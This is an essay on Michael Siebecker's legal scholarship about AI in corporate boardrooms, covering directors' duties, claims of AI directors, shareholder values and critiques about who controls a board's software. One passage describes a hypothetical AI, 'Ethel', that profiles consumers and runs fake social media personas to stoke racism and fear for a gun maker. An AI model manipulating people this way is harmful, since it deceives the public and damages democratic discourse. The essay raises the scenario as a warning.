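# Michael R. Siebecker and the legal debate over AI in corporate boardrooms

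## Directors' duties and the arrival of AI in boardrooms

Michael R. Siebecker is a law professor at the University of Denver who writes about how companies should be run and what they owe to the people they affect. In 2019 he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could make corporate decisions more humane, provided the law first gave directors stronger duties of trust. Other corporate law scholars writing about AI in the boardroom at about the same time started from different questions: who would control such systems, what goals they would pursue, and who would pay for their mistakes.

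Siebecker studied at Yale and then at Columbia, where he earned two law degrees and a doctorate in political science. According to the University of Denver's profile, *Michael Siebecker*, he practised at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore before becoming an academic, and his work combines law and political theory, mainly in corporate law, securities regulation and corporate speech.

His writing on AI grew out of an older project, the discourse theory of the firm. This is his view, drawn from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that corporate power is legitimate only if managers engage fairly and continually with those it affects. In his curriculum vitae Siebecker (2025) lists roughly ten pieces on AI, some of them short blog posts. The main ones are these:

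- *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence* (2019, *Journal of Corporation Law*), on how duties built around "encapsulated trust" could guide boards in using AI. The phrase is the philosopher Russell Hardin's: I trust you when I have reason to expect that you are motivated to take my interests into account. (Siebecker's own list gives the title as *Making Corporate Boards More Humane*.)
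- *The Incompatibility of Artificial Intelligence and Citizens United* (2022, *Ohio State Law Journal*), on whether companies that can use AI to sway voters should keep the broad rights of political speech that the US Supreme Court gave them in 2010.
- *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech* (2023), a post on the same worry for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's blog on corporations.
- *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation* (2024, *Ohio State Law Journal*), on the danger to democracy when AI enters corporate decisions in which the public has no say.
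- *Reconceiving Corporate Rights and Regulation in the AI Era* (2024, *Missouri Law Review*), on principles for revising both the rights and the responsibilities of companies. He summarised it for the Columbia blog in *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025).
- *Revitalizing Corporate Governance for the Quantum Age* (2025, *Just Security*), a short case for holding directors to stricter standards now that they have better analytic tools.
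- *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* (2026, *Cardozo Law Review*), the full version of that case. Siebecker gives the gist in a blog post, *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI* (2026).

The 2019 article and the pieces from 2025 and 2026 deal most directly with boards. All of them propose changes to directors' existing duties, so this section begins with those duties.

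### What directors owe

Shareholders elect a corporation's board of directors but do not run the company themselves. The board appoints and supervises the senior officers and makes the largest decisions itself, such as whether to buy another company. Delaware law matters most in the United States because the great majority of public companies are incorporated there. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do.

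This arrangement creates what economists call an agency problem, the risk that people who run a company for others will serve themselves instead. The worry dates back at least to Adam Smith, whom Möslein quotes in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2017), an early study of AI and company law. Smith remarked that directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they would give their own.

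Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for their benefit. It has two main parts, the duty of care and the duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding. A director who votes to buy a warehouse without looking at a valuation may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests before their own. A director may breach it if she votes for the purchase because she secretly owns the warehouse.

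Courts rarely ask whether a board's decision was a good one. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A shareholder who wants to hold directors liable for a bad decision must overcome that presumption, which usually takes more than showing that the company lost a lot of money. Siebecker lists the usual grounds as fraud, illegality, a conflict of interest or gross negligence, which can include a wholly irrational or wasteful decision.

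Judges adopted the rule because they did not want to discourage directors from taking business risks, and they knew that boards often had to act on limited information. But in practice, plaintiffs find it very hard to prove gross negligence. As Siebecker describes it, directors can usually avoid such a finding by reading summary materials, consulting outside advisers or holding a brief meeting before a major decision. He thinks this approach made sense when better information was hard to get but no longer does, so he wants courts to change the standard of liability.

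### The duty to watch

The business judgment rule deals with decisions, but many corporate disasters involve no decision by the board, such as when employees break the law for years without the directors finding out. Delaware's oversight duty, also known as the Caremark duty, covers these cases. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings.

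The name comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark was a health-care company that incurred criminal liability over an illegal kickback scheme, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to detect and prevent it. The parties settled. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, approved the settlement as fair and explained that the shareholders' claim was weak. To win, they would have had to prove a "sustained or systematic" failure of oversight, such as an "utter failure" to try to put a reasonable reporting system in place.

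In his 2019 article, Siebecker wrongly attributes this decision to the Delaware Supreme Court, although his footnote and his 2026 post both cite the Court of Chancery. The error does not damage his argument, but it obscures the fact that the central test of board oversight began as a trial judge's reasoning about a settlement. The state's highest court did not adopt it until ten years later.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders of a bank claimed that its directors had failed to catch flagrant violations of federal money-laundering laws. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors and confirmed the Caremark standard for director oversight. Under that standard, directors can be liable if they put no reporting system or controls in place at all, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring "red flags" that it raised.

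On either route the plaintiff must show bad faith. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University, stresses that the oversight duty is part of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care, and that carelessness alone does not breach it. So a shareholder who sues over years of undetected bribery needs evidence that the directors never tried to build a system that might have caught it, or that they knew the system was failing and did nothing.

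*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) somewhat improved plaintiffs' chances. The case followed a deadly listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the shareholders had alleged facts suggesting that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, one of the most important concerns for an ice-cream maker. Matera reads the case to mean that courts examine oversight more closely when a risk is critical to the company's business, though plaintiffs must still show bad faith. A later decision, *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility, but directors and officers are still rarely held liable.

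The courts in these cases assumed that a warning would move up through a company until it reached the board or somebody stopped it. Software increasingly handles part of that process. Matera reports that public companies now use AI to monitor compliance and cybersecurity, carry out financial screening and filter internal complaints. A director may therefore depend on an algorithm for much of what she knows about the company, even if the board has never used AI itself.

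### Assisting, deciding and replacing

Whether directors' existing duties are adequate depends a good deal on how much of the decision-making AI does. Möslein borrows a distinction from the technology literature between assisted, augmented and autonomous AI, in which the right to decide belongs respectively to people, to people and machines together, and to machines alone. For boards, a simpler division is between AI that assists directors, AI to which they delegate decisions, and AI that replaces them. The boundaries are not sharp, because a board that always follows its software's advice has effectively delegated its decisions.

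An AI system that only assists directors, for example by summarising board papers or forecasting the effects of a merger, raises little difficulty about authority, because the directors still decide. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. The provision treats experts as persons, so it fits software awkwardly, but it would seem to cover an officer's report that draws on an AI model.

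Delegation is a harder case, in which the board lets a system decide some class of questions, such as when to sell an investment, without a director approving each answer. When Möslein wrote in 2017, neither statutes nor court decisions covered delegation to AI, so he reasoned from the rules on delegation to people. Those rules vary in wording. The model articles for British companies, for example, let directors delegate powers to a "person or committee", which does not literally include a machine. Möslein nonetheless thinks the provision's purpose, to let companies organise their management efficiently, would support a broader reading.

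Möslein finds two limits on delegation that apply in any case. The first is that directors cannot give away the core of management. A New Zealand court held in *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank* (1995) that they may delegate powers and functions but not "the management function itself", and Delaware has a similar rule. The second is that directors must supervise whatever they delegate. For AI, Möslein takes this to mean that they should choose the system carefully, oversee its work and have a basic understanding of how it operates, though they need not follow every detail of the code. These older rules were written with employees in mind and do not settle how directors could supervise a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

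Delaware law does not allow AI to replace human directors. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", which excludes companies as well as machines. Section 141(a) lets a corporation use its charter to transfer the board's powers, but only to a "person or persons", which does not obviously include software. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, accepts that managers must currently be natural persons but argues for granting AI legal personhood so that it could serve as a director or officer, because this would create more value than using it as a tool.

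### The algorithm on the board

The best-known attempt to put a machine on a board took place in Hong Kong. In May 2014 news outlets reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm, had appointed an algorithm called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) to its board of directors, and that it would vote on the firm's investments just as the human members did. Möslein records that VITAL helped to approve two investments, one in Insilico Medicine, which develops computer-assisted methods of finding drugs for ageing, and one in Pathway Pharmaceuticals, which rates personalised cancer therapies. Siebecker, who calls the firm "Deep Market Ventures", repeats a grander claim from a 2017 article on the website Outside Insight that VITAL had saved the firm from bankruptcy after its human directors put too much money into risky biotechnology.

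VITAL, however, never became a director under Hong Kong law. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's founding partner, said that the human directors treated it as a board member "with observer status", and an observer attends meetings without holding a director's office. Siebecker writes that VITAL voted on all investment decisions, but according to Möslein it did not at first have an equal vote on all the firm's financial decisions. It may not have been AI, since a collaborator at the firm said in 2014 that it was not yet what one would call AI and that this was the long-term goal. In *How a DU Expert Is Tackling AI and Corporate Power*, an article about Siebecker's work published by the University of Denver's own news service, Anschuetz notes that VITAL is no longer in use and may have been "merely a publicity stunt". The case is better evidence of how much attention a firm could get by announcing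 an AI director than of whether a machine can do a director's job, for which it is weak evidence.

Siebecker's other example is an AI called Alicia T. In 2016, the Nordic technology company Tieto named it to the leadership team of a single business unit, not to a board of directors.

In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a seat on its board and a vote. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), the fund's chief executive said that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but the fund has kept SKAI on the board as a pilot.

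Most boards use AI for simpler tasks. Joanne McEnteggart, a senior executive at IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, told Birchall in November 2026 that for now AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Some directors go further, including one at a company that often buys others, who asks the AI to argue against every deal. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge that it uses an AI agent to support its board, reportedly for planning agendas and pre-meeting analysis.

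Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and so has an interest in the results, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. The company's chief executive, Pippa Begg, can imagine an AI that interrupts a meeting to disagree with the directors, but thinks giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Siebecker's 2019 argument does not require giving AI a vote. He doubted that AI would replace human directors, and asked how it could help their judgment.

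## Siebecker's case that AI can help boards act morally

In his 2019 article, Siebecker proposes that boards use AI to find out what their shareholders care about, and that the law oblige them to take the answers seriously. A more "humane" company, in his sense, pays closer attention to its shareholders and to its stakeholders, the other people whom a corporation affects, such as workers, customers and local communities. His argument has five steps:

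1. The law lets directors assume that all rational shareholders want to maximise their wealth. A board that acts on this assumption is safe under the business judgment rule, whether or not it is true of the company's own shareholders.
2. It is often untrue. Many shareholders also want companies to protect the environment, respect employees' rights or avoid discrimination, and it is hard to put a price on some of these wishes.
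3. Shareholders have grounds to trust directors only if the directors make a competent effort to learn what they want and take it into account.
4. AI makes that effort much cheaper, because software can search large volumes of data for signs of what investors want.
5. Once the effort is cheap, a board that does not make it will look grossly negligent, and gross negligence forfeits the protection of the business judgment rule.

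Siebecker's two descriptions of the fifth step are not quite consistent. In one passage he predicts that AI will "almost certainly" have this effect, as if courts would reach that result under the present duty of care. Elsewhere he says that present law gives directors no incentive to use AI for honest dialogue with shareholders and no penalty for using it to manipulate them. His conclusion relies on the second description, since he expects AI to make boards more humane only if courts first read a stronger idea of trust into directors' duties.

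He thinks courts could do this with little change to existing doctrine, but the change looks larger. If a shareholder challenged a decision, directors could no longer rely on the presumption in their favour. They would have to show that they had competently considered what shareholders actually wanted.

Siebecker also argues that boards which ignore their shareholders' values are negligent because they help to destroy the market for responsible business. Some investors and customers pay extra for the shares or products of companies they regard as responsible, but only while they can trust what companies tell them. If too many companies exaggerate, the premium will disappear and the market will collapse. This is a good reason to worry about companies in general, but a weaker basis for holding one board liable, since a single board can hardly save or destroy the market, and directors owe their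 duties to their own corporation.

### The six tenets of encapsulated trust

The third step depends on Russell Hardin's idea of encapsulated trust. Siebecker, who had already applied it to companies in 2009, breaks it down into six tenets:

1. Trust is a relationship of agency. The person you trust acts on your behalf and for your benefit.
2. Trust concerns a particular matter. You might trust a colleague to pay you back for a coffee but not to repay a large unsecured loan for a house.
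3. Trust rests on a rational expectation about motives. You may be certain that *The Washington Post* will appear tomorrow, but this is only a prediction unless you have reason to think that your interests motivate the people who publish it.
4. The interests at stake need not be rational, or even spoken. They can come from love or faith, and someone can serve a wish that you never expressed.
5. Trust does not require acquaintance. Students in a class of 500 can trust a professor they have never met if the professor's pay rise depends on serving them well.
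6. Trust requires competence on both sides. You must be able to judge the other person's motives, and that person must be able to do the job. You cannot trust a brother who cannot swim to be your children's lifeguard, however much he loves them.

Siebecker illustrates the fourth tenet with three friends, Michael, John and Adrienne, on holiday in Moscow. John is planning their last day. Michael asks to see the Tretyakov Gallery, while Adrienne would like to visit a market or a botanical garden. John listens to both and then takes them to the Novodevichy Cemetery. Michael complains, but he can still trust John because he knows that John is a loyal friend who has planned good trips before.

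A board could likewise give proper consideration to its shareholders' request to close a coal mine and refuse it without betraying their trust. Directors would have to consider such requests but could turn them down, which is also Siebecker's answer to critics who fear that more engagement with shareholders would let small groups push their own causes at everyone else's expense.

The Moscow case is easy, though, because the cemetery has the monumental tombs of famous artists and is close to gardens and markets, so John gives both friends much of what they asked for. A board that must choose between higher wages and higher dividends may have no such option. Michael can also rely on years of friendship, whereas most shareholders have never met a director. Like the students, they would have to rely on incentives, which Siebecker wants the law to provide.

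A legal penalty may not make directors care about shareholders' interests, since they might consult shareholders only to avoid being sued. In a footnote, Siebecker says that penalties seem compatible with encapsulated trust when they enforce the duty of trust itself, but he cites one of Hardin's own books for the contrary view.

### What AI would do for a board

The first benefit Siebecker expects is better dialogue between companies and their shareholders. When he wrote, the asset manager BlackRock was already using algorithms to search company communications for patterns that human readers might miss, and one investor relations firm predicted that software would soon detect changes of tone among investors on conference calls. Companies could use similar tools to learn what their shareholders want. He would also read the duty of loyalty to require more disclosure of a company's social record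 and political activities, so that shareholders could judge whether directors had listened. But the same technology can tailor messages to keep each investor comfortable, and Siebecker thinks only a stronger duty would push managers to listen.

AI could also help boards detect wrongdoing. Siebecker complains that under the *Caremark* standard, directors can meet their duties while crime persists inside the company. He wants boards at least to compare the costs and benefits of the AI compliance tools on the market, counting the damage a scandal does to a company's standing with customers and investors. They would not have to buy a tool whose value was unproven. But if the benefits outweighed the cost, he suggests, refusing to adopt it might count as an "utter failure" of judgment. This stretches the phrase, which in *Caremark* described a failure even to try. A board that considers a compliance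 tool and wrongly rejects it has made a bad decision, but that falls short of bad faith, so here too the law would have to change for his argument to succeed.

The last benefit, which gives the article its title, is that boards could bring moral considerations into their decisions. Many ethicists complain that algorithms are insensitive to morality, and Siebecker does not claim to have found a morally sensitive one. In his account, directors use AI to learn what shareholders and others value, then do the moral reasoning themselves. They might learn that a clothing company's shareholders worry about pay in its overseas factories, but they would still have to decide what a fair wage was and whether to pay it. He also hopes that software will take over routine compliance work and leave directors more time to think about the company's goals and values.

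Much then depends on who the directors are. According to Siebecker, white men in their mid-sixties held about 70% of board seats at Fortune 500 companies, and he associates such uniformity with bias and a failure to see risks. He expects AI to create a need for more curious directors who are comfortable with data and change.

Encapsulated trust requires a board to consider workers and local communities mainly when its shareholders care about them, because the board must understand what its shareholders want. It gives employees no claim of their own if shareholders do not care about them. Siebecker sometimes writes as though encapsulated trust required attention to everyone a company affects, but directors' duties to the corporation and its shareholders do not imply this.

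### Facial recognition as a test

Siebecker tests his framework on two problems that AI poses for boards. One is bias, in which an algorithm gives systematically prejudiced results, often because its training data reflect people's prejudices. The other is pandering, by which he means satisfying immediate preferences at the expense of long-term interests.

He uses facial recognition to illustrate both. In January 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that Amazon's software, which police forces were using, was less accurate for people with darker skin. Many business executives urged Amazon not to sell it to the police, but Amazon decided at the time to continue. Google had been more cautious over similar concerns. Siebecker says that it halted sales, although the December 2018 article he cites says that Google had chosen not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had dealt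 with the policy questions. For Siebecker, a company panders to the market if it sells such a product for short-term profit and ignores the damage to communities and to trust in the police.

Encapsulated trust does not clearly favour either company's decision. Amazon's board would have met the standard if it had used AI to survey its shareholders, learned that most of them wanted the revenue, considered the objections of the rest and carried on selling. Google's board would have met it too if it had asked its own shareholders and then held the product back. Even if most of Amazon's shareholders had opposed the sales, the Moscow example implies that the board could have listened to them and still continued selling. The duty might have made the problem harder for directors to ignore, since they would have had to ask about it, but it would not have required either decision.

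Siebecker's example of the professor has the same feature. In one version, the professor's pay rise depends on whether students find the class entertaining, and in another, on whether colleagues think it challenges students to improve themselves and the world. He says the students can trust the professor in both versions, even though the first is nearly a textbook example of pandering.

Siebecker accepts the point. He asks whether encapsulated trust would require directors to pursue a "Pareto utopia", in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, or would let society sink into an "idiocracy", after Mike Judge's film about people who live only to satisfy their basic desires. He calls this a false choice, because fiduciary duty prescribes a process of paying attention to shareholders' interests but specifies "precious little" about their content.

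In the final part of the article, however, he uses the idea of "sustainability" to reach a more demanding conclusion, that directors must think about the common good. He says encapsulated trust is meant to sustain the bond between managers and the people they serve, so directors must maintain the conditions in which that bond can thrive. Those conditions include a sustainable social, political and economic environment, which AI could damage.

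The early steps of the argument are reasonable. A company ruined by corruption cannot serve its shareholders, so directors who want to keep shareholders' trust should try to prevent corruption. But it does not follow that directors must consider the common good, because a company can keep its shareholders' trust for years while harming other people. Biased facial recognition software might repeatedly lead police to stop the wrong person and still make money for satisfied shareholders. To rule this out, Siebecker needs a further premise, either that directors owe something directly to outsiders or that shareholders themselves object to such harms. The first would be a new duty, and the second would make directors' obligations depend again on what shareholders want. His conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, because he says he means only to show that directors must consider the common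 good, without settling what it requires.

### How many investors have moral preferences?

Siebecker's argument therefore depends heavily on what shareholders want, and his evidence for this is mostly the size of the market for responsible investment. He reports that, as of 2018, investors in the United States had invested more than $11.6 trillion using at least one socially responsible strategy. He puts the worldwide market at $86 trillion in some passages and $89 trillion in others.

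The worldwide figure is weak evidence because it counts all the assets owned or managed by those who had signed the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment, a pledge to screen investments on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. It does not show how much of that money they invested differently as a result. Elsewhere in the article Siebecker values all the world's public companies at more than $87 trillion, so on his reading the market for morality would be about as big as the world's stock markets.

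The American figure comes from US SIF, an association that promotes sustainable investment, and its totals have changed a great deal since then. S&P Global (2022) reported that the total fell from $17.1 trillion in 2020 to $8.4 trillion at the start of 2022. In its latest count, published in December, US SIF (2025) found $6.6 trillion, or 11% of a US market of $61.7 trillion.

Much of the fall is due to changes in method. In 2022 US SIF began to require more detail about the ESG criteria that investors applied. According to GreenMoney, a publication on sustainable investing, it stopped counting all of a money manager's assets if the firm said it considered ESG issues throughout its business but named no specific criteria. US SIF also believed that some managers had reported lower figures in response to a disclosure rule proposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two years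 later, US SIF (2024) changed its method again and used SEC filings to set what it called a "new baseline" of $6.5 trillion. GreenMoney's *History of US Trends Reports and Sustainable Investing Milestones* adds that the new method dealt with double counting. The drop from $11.6 trillion to $6.6 trillion therefore does not show that investors have lost interest in moral questions, though it probably means that the 2018 total included a lot of money only loosely connected to them.

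Even the smaller total is an imperfect guide to moral preferences, since a fund may avoid coal companies only because it expects them to lose money. US SIF's *US Sustainable Investing Trends 2025/2026* (2025) surveyed 270 institutions and found that their leading motives were client demand, risk management and long-term returns. Fewer prioritized positive impact than in 2024. Client demand may reflect clients' moral views, but the survey's summary does not separate those views from a wish for good returns.

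Morningstar's *ESG Funds* cites a survey by the Morgan Stanley Sustainability Institute in which 88% of individual investors worldwide expressed interest in sustainable investing, yet investors withdrew more money from sustainable funds in 2025 than they put in. In the United States, sustainable funds attracted net inflows in the second quarter of 2026 after 14 straight quarters of outflows, according to Morningstar's *Global ESG Flows Q2 2026*.

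Voting choices come closer to what Siebecker needs, because people can show how they want companies to behave without moving their money. The investment manager Vanguard lets investors in its Investor Choice programme select a policy for voting on company matters. Segal (2026) reports in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* that younger investors chose the ESG-focused policy twice as often as older ones, and women chose it significantly more often than men.

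This evidence supports a modest version of Siebecker's second step. Some shareholders care about more than wealth, others do not, and the mix probably varies by company. A board that wants to know its shareholders' views would therefore have to ask them, which is most of what his argument requires. The evidence does not support his claim that neglectful boards endanger an $89 trillion market, which weakens his case for calling them grossly negligent. It also raises a problem he leaves open. If younger and older shareholders want different things, the board needs some way to weigh their wishes, for example by counting people or by counting shares, and encapsulated trust does not supply one.

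### Voters and the discourse theory

Software that can work out what people care about can also help a company change their minds. Siebecker's later articles emphasize this danger, especially in politics, where companies have had broad speech rights since the *Citizens United* decision.

In his CLS Blue Sky Blog post on the 2022 article, Siebecker imagines a firearms maker called Fun Guns whose sales are falling because the law restricts how it can advertise online. The company hires consultants with an AI called Ethel, which predicts that people will buy more guns if they become more racist, more nationalistic and more afraid of the government. Ethel builds a profile of each consumer from online records. It then creates fake people on social media who win the consumers' confidence and stir up these feelings without openly advertising a gun.

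Siebecker says that the story "fairly closely describes" strategies already in use, but his evidence does not fully support this. He cites reports linking gun sales to the promotion of social unrest. He also cites efforts to influence the 2016 presidential election by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the Russian Internet Research Agency, a propaganda operation. Those efforts show that organisations were willing to use such techniques on voters, but not that ordinary companies were secretly using them to sell their products.

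He responded in 2022 by questioning whether companies should keep such broad constitutional rights, particularly if software increasingly determines what they say. He still thought AI might help directors make more humane decisions, but he wanted limits on the harm it could do outside the company.

The 2024 article returns to directors' duties and offers the discourse theory of the firm as an answer to the danger. In his summary of the article, Siebecker draws four requirements from Habermas. Companies would need rules and incentives that encourage people to express their ideas independently, give affected groups a fair part in decisions, ensure respectful consideration of different views, and allow everyone to revise their positions after discussion. Managers would have to use AI to understand what shareholders want, not to manipulate them. He told Anschuetz that he was asking only for "a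 duty of discourse", a small addition to existing law which he said "will save democracy".

Such a duty would probably not stop Fun Guns. If the board had to disclose its political activities and discuss them with the people they affected, a secret campaign would be much harder to run. But if the board only had to understand its shareholders, and they were happy with the profits, it could continue the campaign. Siebecker moves between these two versions of the duty in his summary. He says that managers should use AI to learn "actual shareholder preferences" and serve the company's owners, but his case for democratic legitimacy depends on also giving consumers and other stakeholders a voice. Many of the voters whom Ethel deceives would own no shares in Fun Guns, so only the broader version would protect them. Even then, the company's managers would control the AI that reported the voters'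 views to the board.

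## Who controls a board's AI and whose values it serves

Siebecker expects directors to use AI to learn what their shareholders want. But in most companies, whoever buys the software, chooses its data and passes its findings to the board answers to the chief executive. Law professors Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche examine this problem in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller ask what goals future companies run entirely by software should have.

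### The tech nirvana fallacy

Enriques and Zetzsche call the comparison of flawed human institutions with an idealised technology the "tech nirvana fallacy". The economist Harold Demsetz identified the original nirvana fallacy in 1969, when he criticised people for comparing real markets with a perfect alternative that did not exist.

Enriques and Zetzsche are mainly responding to scholars who expect technology to make boards largely unnecessary. David Yermack, for example, predicted that companies would post their transactions on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, so that anyone could draw up a company's accounts at any time. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggested that algorithms might eventually make better governance decisions than people, because they can process more information and have no interests of their own.

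Scandals like the one at Wells Fargo help explain the appeal of replacing a human board with AI. Employees of the American bank opened about 3.5 million accounts without their customers' knowledge, and the scandal cost the bank more than $4.5 billion. Enriques and Zetzsche accepted that human boards often fail. They thought replacing a board with a machine would be justified if the machine did the job better, even if it was far from perfect, but they did not expect this in the foreseeable future.

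Some of their technical reasons are now outdated. They said machines could not be trained in ethics because ethical norms are fuzzy, and they doubted that software could handle a board's delicate conversations with investors. Language models now discuss moral trade-offs in ordinary English. But the article's main objection is about who controls the software, and that objection becomes more serious as the software becomes more persuasive.

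Siebecker avoids the simple form of the fallacy because he keeps human directors in charge and warns that companies could use AI to manipulate people. But he relies on AI to give directors an accurate picture of their shareholders, so the objection about control applies to him too.

### How managers' interests get into the software

Enriques and Zetzsche argue that software does not remove the agency problem, because self-interested managers can influence the software at several points. Suppose a board wants to know whether shareholders would support a wage rise for the company's lowest-paid workers. The chief executive's bonus depends on this year's profit, so she hopes the answer is no.

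1. She chooses the tool. A company's head of technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Suppliers know who will buy their products and have reason to design them to suit those buyers.
2. She configures it. She might have the software analyse calls with professional fund managers, who ask mostly about profit margins, and leave out letters from small shareholders. She might also ask about "higher labour costs" instead of "fair pay".
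3. She interprets the results. Her staff write the summary that goes to the board. Experienced directors know that a chief executive may be selective, but they may trust the same selection more when it comes from a computer. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that they could become the executives' puppets "without the slightest suspicion".

The chief executive has not falsified anything. Every call took place, and the software may have analysed them all correctly.

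Enriques and Zetzsche use executive pay as an example. Equilar sells software that scores executives' pay against their performance and compares them with executives at similar companies. If those companies all pay too much, a tool that learns from them will probably recommend overpaying too. Designing a better pay package would require detailed information about the company's own plans, and most of that information comes from the executives whose pay is at stake.

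Their argument rests on incentives and on the well-known fact that executives control most of the information that reaches a board. This is good evidence that the risk exists, but it does not show how often the risk leads to bad decisions, and they do not document a case in which executives skewed a board's AI in this way.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition would solve the problem by leading some suppliers to build a reputation for serving shareholders. They expect a few large suppliers to dominate the market. The most useful software is also tailored to a single company with help from its managers, and outsiders have no accepted standards for judging the result. They add that a company would not need the software if the managers who buy it had exactly the same interests as shareholders. This goes too far, because a perfectly loyal manager might still want help reading 100,000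 customer complaints.

Their recommendations for boards are fairly traditional. A committee of independent directors should oversee the company's governance software. This could be a new technology committee or part of an existing committee. It would monitor negotiations with the people who write the code, review the settings of the most important algorithms and perhaps have a say in what the company pays its own programmers. Managers would still run the company's technology, because a committee that chose every product would slow the business down.

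They would also require listed companies to disclose these arrangements, including whether any director is a technology expert and how the board oversees the design of the code. But they oppose requiring companies to get a licence for such software, because regulators would probably lack the expertise and a system that keeps learning could soon differ from the version regulators had approved. They also oppose forcing companies to publish the code, because rivals could copy it and outsiders could not test it properly without the company's data.

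Enriques and Zetzsche admit that their committee would have trouble, because experts can review a learning algorithm only to a limited extent and independent directors know less about the company than its managers do. Armour and Eidenmüller, who see a strong case for a similar committee on data, report that only 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013.

### Would stronger duties be enough?

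Siebecker seems to have worked mostly separately from these scholars. Enriques and Zetzsche released their article as a working paper in May 2019 and Armour and Eidenmüller released theirs in August, a few months before Siebecker's article appeared. The two pairs cite each other, and both cite the legal scholar Martin Petrin, who predicted that AI would take over company management. Neither pair cites Siebecker. His survey of AI in business and his account of directors' duties cite none of them, although he uses some of the same earlier work, such as Möslein's. His best reply to the objection about control therefore has to come from arguments he made for other purposes.

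The reply is that stronger duties would change managers' incentives. Siebecker applies his idea of trust to officers as well as directors, and he points out that agency law already limits the motives and incentives of people who act for others. The duty of discourse he proposed in 2024 would also forbid managers from using AI to manipulate shareholders. A chief executive who arranged the wage survey to get a convenient answer would then breach her duty, and shareholders could sue her.

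He could also say that AI lets directors check up on managers. In his 2026 post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he writes that the new tools can show when management's assumptions are fragile and identify risks before they turn into scandals.

This partly answers the objection. The threat of a lawsuit would probably deter a chief executive from deleting the small shareholders' letters. It would have less effect on how she words the question, because honest people can disagree about whether to ask about fair pay or labour costs. Shareholders would struggle to prove that she had chosen the wording disloyally, especially since most of the evidence would be in her office.

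Directors could also do everything Siebecker asks, consulting the AI and thinking carefully about its findings, and still be misled. The software won't reveal management's weak assumptions if management decides which assumptions it tests. For his reform to work, directors would need their own access to the system and would need to see the questions and the data. Enriques and Zetzsche's committee could give them this. The committee would in turn benefit from his stronger duties, since independent directors are busy and may not look closely unless the law gives them a reason to. The two proposals would work better together than alone, although neither would make a subtle bias easy to detect.

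### Companies without human directors

Armour and Eidenmüller distinguish between AI that helps managers and AI that replaces them. They expect the first kind to reduce some agency problems, because software carries out routine instructions more faithfully than employees do. But decisions about how to set up and test the software then matter more. They cite Enriques and Zetzsche on this point and say the total cost of such problems may not fall but "rather just change shape".

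They also describe a problem that affects even honest managers, "dashboard myopia". Machine learning works towards outcomes a company can measure, such as share price or turnover. Managers who rely on it may neglect what is hard to measure, including ethical questions, long-term risks and harm to outsiders. This complicates Siebecker's case, which depends on shareholder wishes that are hard to measure. A board's software might calculate the cost of a wage rise to the nearest dollar but only roughly estimate how many shareholders would think it fair.

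For the second kind of AI, they begin with what they call self-driving subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls. It often has one narrow purpose, so software could run it without being able to do everything a human manager does. Their main example is a taxi firm that sets up a separate company for each self-driving taxi. Software would drive the car, take orders, send out bills and make the company's other decisions.

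The Cayman Islands do not require a company's directors to be human. Delaware does, but Armour and Eidenmüller mention a disputed reading of its law under which a company's charter could eliminate the board.

The taxi firm would save on labour and limit what it could lose in an accident. Suppose one taxi company owns a car worth $50,000 and nothing else, and the car causes injuries worth $1 million. The victims can normally claim only against that company, so they recover at most $50,000 and cannot take the parent firm's other taxis. The company also has no human managers who might worry about being sued personally. Investors in the parent could still take action against its directors for setting up the subsidiary in this way, but that would do little for the victims.

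Armour and Eidenmüller define an algorithmic failure as an unlawful act by an algorithm that may seriously harm people outside the company. They think the possibility of such failures will change the purpose of corporate law, which now mostly helps investors and managers cooperate at low cost. If software runs companies, they expect the law's main purpose will increasingly be to protect everyone else.

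### Setting the goals

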